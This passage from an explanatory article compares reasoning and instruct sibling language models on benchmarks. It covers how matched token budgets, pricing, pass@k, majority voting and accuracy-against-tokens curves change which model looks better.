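The two modes of each hybrid model share the same weights, and their scores differ by at most 3.5 points in either direction. The instruct models in the AAAI study lead their reasoning siblings by 13 to 40 points. Distraction of the size seen in hybrids can't explain gaps that large, so the reasoning models' extra training is more likely to be the main cause. That training may also have made them more prone to distraction than a hybrid.

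Closing the reasoning section also left all four AAAI models far below their siblings on IFEval. This is consistent with training having caused a lasting loss of instruction-following ability, but the test doesn't isolate that loss, because the developers hadn't trained these models to answer that way. OpenThinker-7B's MMLU-Pro score fell to 16.0% under the same treatment, which suggests that the unfamiliar format itself caused some failures.

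Part of s1.1-32B's problem seems to be getting from the trace to the answer. On MMLU-Pro it scored 43.8% with its own trace and 69.6% with GPT-4o's summary, slightly above its instruct sibling's 67.1%. GPT-4o may have corrected some mistakes, but the result makes a large-scale loss of knowledge unlikely. On IFEval, the summary recovered less than half of the drop in score.

The training data also differed in breadth. The preprint by Zhao and colleagues lists 1,000 reasoning examples for s1.1 and 114,000 for OpenThinker, covering maths, science, programming and puzzles. R1-Distill-70B had 800,000 examples, a quarter of them general rather than reasoning tasks, and its IFEval score fell the least. It also started from a larger and newer instruct model, so the general examples may not explain the smaller drop. Training one instruct model twice on the same reasoning traces, once with general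 examples and once without, would test whether they do.

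## Comparing siblings at equal tokens or equal cost

Reasoning models usually write several times as much text as their instruct siblings, so part of their lead in maths may come from using more tokens. When an evaluator limits the number of tokens, the ranking can change. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, a reasoning model limited to 700 tokens per problem scored 28.9% on AMC23 when it wrote a reasoning trace and 51.3% when it skipped the trace.

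### Skipping the trace

The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. To make it skip the trace, the researchers started each response with the trace's opening marker, the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and the closing marker. Because the response already contained a finished trace, the model went on to the solution, which could still include worked steps.

With no token limit, skipping the reasoning trace made little difference to accuracy in formal theorem proving, where a program checks each proof, and used less than a third of the tokens. In contest maths and coding, skipping the trace lowered accuracy on a single attempt.

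The researchers then matched the budgets by forcing an answer from any response that reached the limit. On the maths contests, the model did better without its trace when the budget was below about 3,000 tokens, but at about 3,500 tokens it did better with the trace if it had only one attempt. On LiveCodeBench, the trace helped even at low budgets, probably because skipping it saved few tokens there.

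The low-budget result resembles Qwen3-8B's under small shared caps, since a trace cut off after 700 tokens often hasn't reached an answer. The matched-budget comparison did not include the instruct model, so its result doesn't apply to instruct models. DeepSeek trained the reasoning model on reasoning traces, which may improve its solutions even when it skips the trace. In the test without a limit, the instruct model of the same size trailed far behind on AIME and LiveCodeBench, whether or not the reasoning model wrote a trace.

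### Spending the difference on more attempts

A model that writes shorter responses can make more attempts with the same number of tokens. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B averaged 744 tokens per question with thinking on and 153 with it off. One response with thinking therefore uses as many tokens as 4.9 responses without it, between four attempts (612 tokens) and five (765). The attempts need some random sampling, because at temperature 0 they would be nearly identical.

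The evaluator then has to turn several answers into one score. The correct answer to the train question is 145 minutes. If five attempts give 145, 135, 145, 205 and 145, the majority answer is 145, and anyone can find it by counting votes without knowing the correct answer. If the attempts give 145, 135, 135, 85 and 135, the majority answer is 135 and the model fails the question.

Pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts is right, would count both questions as solved. In the second case, though, a user looking at the five answers has no way to tell that the 145 is the correct one. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability p, and k independent attempts,

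pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Random guessing on a four-option test is right 25% of the time, so its pass@5 is 76%. Pass@k describes usable performance only when something can check the answers, such as a proof checker or a complete set of software tests. In theorem proving, several attempts without a reasoning trace matched the accuracy of full traces while using a quarter of the tokens.

For maths contests, the researchers tried majority voting and a vote weighted by the model's apparent confidence in each answer. Each cell gives the score with the trace, then without it.

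| Benchmark and limit per attempt | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote | At least one attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24, 3,500 tokens | 43.3 / 46.7 | 46.7 / 50.0 | 73.3 / 77.3 |
| AIME25, 3,500 tokens | 30.0 / 33.3 | 30.0 / 33.3 | 40.0 / 53.7 |
| AMC23, 2,400 tokens | 77.5 / 77.5 | 77.5 / 85.0 | 92.5 / 95.0 |

Each AIME lead under voting is one problem out of 30, so these results are close to a tie. The clearest gap is 13.7 points on AIME25, in the results that require a checker. Skipping the trace evidently let the model reach more correct answers, but voting often failed to select them.

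Voting helps more when a model's mistakes are random. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B gets about 93% of GSM8K questions right. If it had a 93% chance of getting each question right, at least three of five attempts would be right 99.7% of the time. If it instead failed the same 7% of questions every time, voting would not improve its score.

Majority voting can use many more tokens for only a small gain. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) asks AI agents to organise scattered information into a hierarchy. Majority voting over three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra used three times the tokens of a single run and raised the average score by 0.5 points. Using the answer key to pick the best of the three runs raised it by 4.5 points.

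### What the evaluator can hold equal

"Equal resources" can mean at least five things, and each gives Qwen3-8B a different number of attempts with thinking off.

| Held equal | What the evaluator matches | Attempts with thinking off, for one with thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Output cap | The most the model may write in one response | 1 |
| Average tokens | The tokens it actually writes | 4.9 |
| Computation | The arithmetic needed to produce them | About 5 |
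| Price | The bill for input and output | Fewer than 4.9 |
| Waiting time | The time until the final answer | Many, if they run in parallel |

A model may use far fewer tokens than its cap allows. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, models at medium effort used only 7% to 20% of their reasoning budget. Readers therefore learn little from a budget reported without the number of tokens used.

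Siblings of the same size use roughly equal computation to generate the same number of tokens, unless the traces are very long. The model compares each new token with every earlier one, so a single response of 10,000 tokens needs about ten times as many comparisons as ten responses of 1,000. This extra computation hardly matters at the lengths typical of GSM8K.

Price also includes the prompt:

cost = input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens

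Providers bill the reasoning trace as output. OpenAI charged $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2. At that one-to-eight ratio, a 4,000-token prompt costs as much as 500 output tokens. If Qwen3-8B's response lengths stayed the same with such a prompt, a thinking response would cost the equivalent of 1,244 output tokens, including the prompt, and a direct response 653. One thinking response would then cost only as much as 1.9 direct ones, unless the provider discounted repeated prompts.

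Comparing models by waiting time favours short attempts most, because they can run in parallel. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, several attempts without a reasoning trace scored 55.8% on OlympiadBench, in a ninth of the time that one attempt with a full trace took to score 54.1%. The researchers counted time as the length of the longest attempt, so the time saving doesn't reflect the total tokens used across all attempts.

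*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) combines these measures by putting a price on mistakes and delays. On difficult MATH questions, reasoning models were better value than non-reasoning models once a mistake cost more than $0.20. When waiting also cost up to $5 a minute, reasoning models were generally better value only if a mistake cost more than $10. At $10 a minute, the threshold rose to $100.

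### List prices and actual costs

A model with a lower price per token can cost more to use. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on 12 tasks. In 32% of comparisons between two models on a task, the model with the lower list price cost more, by a factor of up to 28. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below that of GPT-5.4, but Gemini cost 38% more across all the tasks.

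The first version of the study, which covered nine tasks, shows how this happens. On one AIME problem about a lottery, GPT-5.2 wrote 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 11,749. Both got the right answer, with final solutions of similar length, but Gemini's response cost about 2.5 times as much. When Chen and colleagues excluded the cost of thinking tokens, the number of reversals fell by 70%.

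The 28-fold reversal in that version was between Gemini 3 Flash, which cost $219.50 on the MMLU-Pro questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which cost $7.84. Haiku apparently ran without extended thinking, because the paper then gives a 6.2-fold example "among models that all employ extended thinking". The most extreme case therefore reflects the effect of turning reasoning on more than differences between reasoning models.

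Newer models show the same pattern. In *RealityBench* (2026), a test of describing physical work from images, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cost $2.50 per million output tokens. It used no thinking tokens, and the whole test cost $0.73. Gemma 4 26B-A4B cost $0.60 per million output tokens, but it averaged 1,325 thinking tokens per item and cost $1.24 in total.

Sibling models may have the same list price. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Grok-4.20 at $2.50 per million output tokens. Any difference in their cost on the same prompts comes from how many tokens they output, which the evaluator has to measure.

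Chen and colleagues found that the number of thinking tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7 when they repeated the same query to the same model, so one run isn't enough to measure token use for a single query. Much of this variation averages out over a benchmark with hundreds of questions.

*The Price of Thinking* (2026) points to two limits of the price study. The study ran each model at only one reasoning setting, and it analysed cost separately from quality, even though a cheap response is of little use if it is wrong.

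One way to combine the two is cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. The security company Irregular proposed this measure for cyber tasks, as AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains. (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.) The AIME25 results for Qwen3-4B make a useful example:

| Model | Tokens per problem | Accuracy | Tokens per correct answer |
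|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 5,500 | 20.2% | 27,200 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 22,300 | 68.3% | 32,700 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 7,400 | 46.1% | 16,100 |

With thinking on, the hybrid wrote four times as many tokens per problem but only 20% more per correct answer. The newer instruct model used the fewest tokens per correct answer, although it solved a third fewer problems than the hybrid with thinking on. A model that uses fewer tokens per correct answer may still be unable to solve some problems however often it tries, and this measure doesn't show that.

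Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, propose another combined measure, the Token Economy Score. The three work for Lenovo, which sells servers for running AI models. Their formula is

score = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (tokens with reasoning / tokens without).

For the hybrid Qwen3-4B, the score is 48.1 / 4.05 = 11.9 on AIME25 and 11.8 / 4.65 = 2.5 on GPQA. This fits the broader finding that reasoning is most worthwhile in competition maths and least worthwhile on tests that depend mainly on knowledge. But the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the newer instruct model instead of the hybrid with thinking off, the GPQA score drops to −3.4, because the instruct model is more accurate than the hybrid with thinking on.

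When reasoning lowers accuracy by the same amount in two models, the formula gives the one that writes more tokens a score closer to zero, which makes it look better. Wani and colleagues also had to exclude one pair of Grok 4.20 models from their averages. On IFBench, the non-reasoning version wrote 870,000 tokens and the reasoning version 48,000, perhaps because the non-reasoning version got stuck in a loop.

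### Reading accuracy-against-tokens curves

A graph of accuracy against tokens shows how each model's accuracy changes as the token budget grows, which a single ratio does not. Readers can use it to compare two models' accuracy at the same number of tokens, or the number of tokens each needs to reach the same accuracy.

If one model's curve is above the other's everywhere, that model is the better choice at every budget tested, but if the curves cross, the ranking depends on the budget. Where they cross depends on whether the axis shows the token cap or the average number of tokens used. These two numbers differ widely for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K.

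The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, plots accuracy against tokens with one point for each model. On new, difficult problems, reasoning models consistently beat their non-thinking counterparts with a few thousand extra tokens. The team plotted tokens instead of prices because prices change. It left Qwen3-Next Thinking off the graph for text problems as an outlier because it averaged about 30,000 tokens. With only one point per model, readers can't tell how a reasoning model would do with fewer tokens, or whether its sibling could catch up if given more.

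*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) traces fuller curves for two reasoning models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3-32B, and two non-reasoning Llama models, at caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The table shows which model led at three of the caps.

| Benchmark | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% |
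| MATH-500 | Llama-3.3 70B, 21.3% | Llama-3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% |
| GPQA | Llama-3 8B, 7.1% | Llama-3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% |

The leader on GSM8K clearly changes, but GPT-OSS's leads on the other two benchmarks at 4,096 tokens are small enough to be chance. The smallest model's first place on GPQA also means little, because even at 512 tokens, where it still led, it scored 21.2%, worse than random guessing. It led mainly because the other models gave even fewer responses that were both finished and correct.

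Even at 4,096 tokens, the cap cut off 59.7% of Qwen3-32B's GPQA responses. On MATH-500 at that cap, GPT-OSS led overall, but Qwen3-32B led on the questions that all four models finished. Guedes de Souza and Panisson distinguish the ability to answer given enough tokens from the ability to answer within the budget, and consider both legitimate to measure.

Another of their findings is less convincing. Between 3% and 19% of questions went from right to wrong as the token cap rose, even when they counted only finished responses, and they attribute this to overthinking. But the cap was a software setting that the model didn't see, and the temperature was 0, so a response that finishes within 1,024 tokens should be the same under a cap of 4,096. Small rounding differences on the servers are a more likely cause.

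An evaluator can trace such a curve by stopping one long run at several points or by running the model separately with different budgets. In a note on measures of ability, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, warns that the two methods give the same curve only if the model's work doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. For example, a model told it has 500 tokens may work differently from one told it has 50,000.

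### Better answers or earlier stopping

A model with a short trace may lead at a small budget because it reasons better in those tokens or only because it has finished. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) separated these explanations in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* by comparing pairs of runs on the same question after the same number of reasoning tokens and recording whether each had finished. If a run hadn't finished, they closed its trace and took the answer letter the model gave the highest probability.

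In one test of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, a run at low or medium effort was allowed to finish, and a high-effort run on the same question was then cut to the same length. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. Most of the advantage at 512 tokens came from runs that had already finished, so a graph of accuracy against tokens could misleadingly suggest that the models reason better at lower effort. When both runs were still going, the differences were smaller and didn't consistently favour either. High effort could also reach a higher final accuracy when allowed to finish.

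Telling Qwen3-14B to be concise and prioritize an early, usable answer had a different effect. After 512 tokens on MMLU-Pro, the instruction raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%, and the share of runs that had finished with a correct answer rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. Accuracy was also 2.7 points higher among pairs in which neither run had finished, so the unfinished reasoning had improved a little too. After 2,048 tokens, the overall gain was only 1.0 point and could have been chance.

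An instruct model's lead over its reasoning sibling at a small budget may come from finishing its answers sooner, so it isn't by itself evidence of better reasoning. Carlon and colleagues recommend reporting the share of correct answers finished by the deadline separately from the accuracy of answers taken from interrupted runs.

### When equal spending hides what a model can do

Developers train reasoning models to use long responses, so limiting one to its sibling's tokens or cost can hide its gains from that training, as the 16K cap did with Qwen3-4B on AIME25. A score under such a limit may be too low to be useful to an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do, for example to judge whether it could be dangerous.

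In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, OpenAI reasoning researcher Noam Brown argued that single scores hide trends in both capability and safety. He proposed plotting performance against computation and updating safety frameworks to account for realistic use with large budgets.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from AISI. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with much larger budgets than most published tests allow. The budgets cover everything a model reads and writes during a task. The gains are averages over the six models.

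| Benchmark | Typical budget | AISI's budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

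The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and a run counted as a success if any answer was right. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Even 8.3 points may overstate what a user would get, since the user would still have to pick the right answer. McFadyen and colleagues report that scoring only the first or last answer lowered success rates on most benchmarks but didn't change their conclusions about larger budgets.

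Comparisons between reasoning models of different generations, rather than between siblings, have influenced how evaluators set budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define the smallest budget at which a model stops solving new tasks. Its earlier runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and repeated runs.

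METR has used token limits high enough for the success rate to level off. By contrast, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs FrontierMath, used a fixed budget in a September 2026 benchmark of 68 open mathematical problems. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, models must prove or disprove each one within its budget. In another Epoch AI benchmark, where models rebuild existing software, a recent model used up to a billion tokens.

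A full curve of accuracy against spending isn't always worth the expense. METR notes that a single score is enough when accuracy barely changes. The *ReasonLab* results suggest that this is common on multiple-choice tests, where accuracy rose sharply when the researchers turned reasoning on and then changed little with more tokens. A model's maximum accuracy can also be hard to define, because on some tasks accuracy keeps rising as spending increases. For those tasks, METR suggests reporting how much accuracy improves with each increase in budget.

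McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range, so that the models are not all held to a small limit. For siblings, the range could start at the instruct model's usual output length and extend to where the reasoning model's accuracy levels off. At the upper end, the instruct model would use its budget for repeated attempts, with a majority vote to choose the answer where no checker is available.
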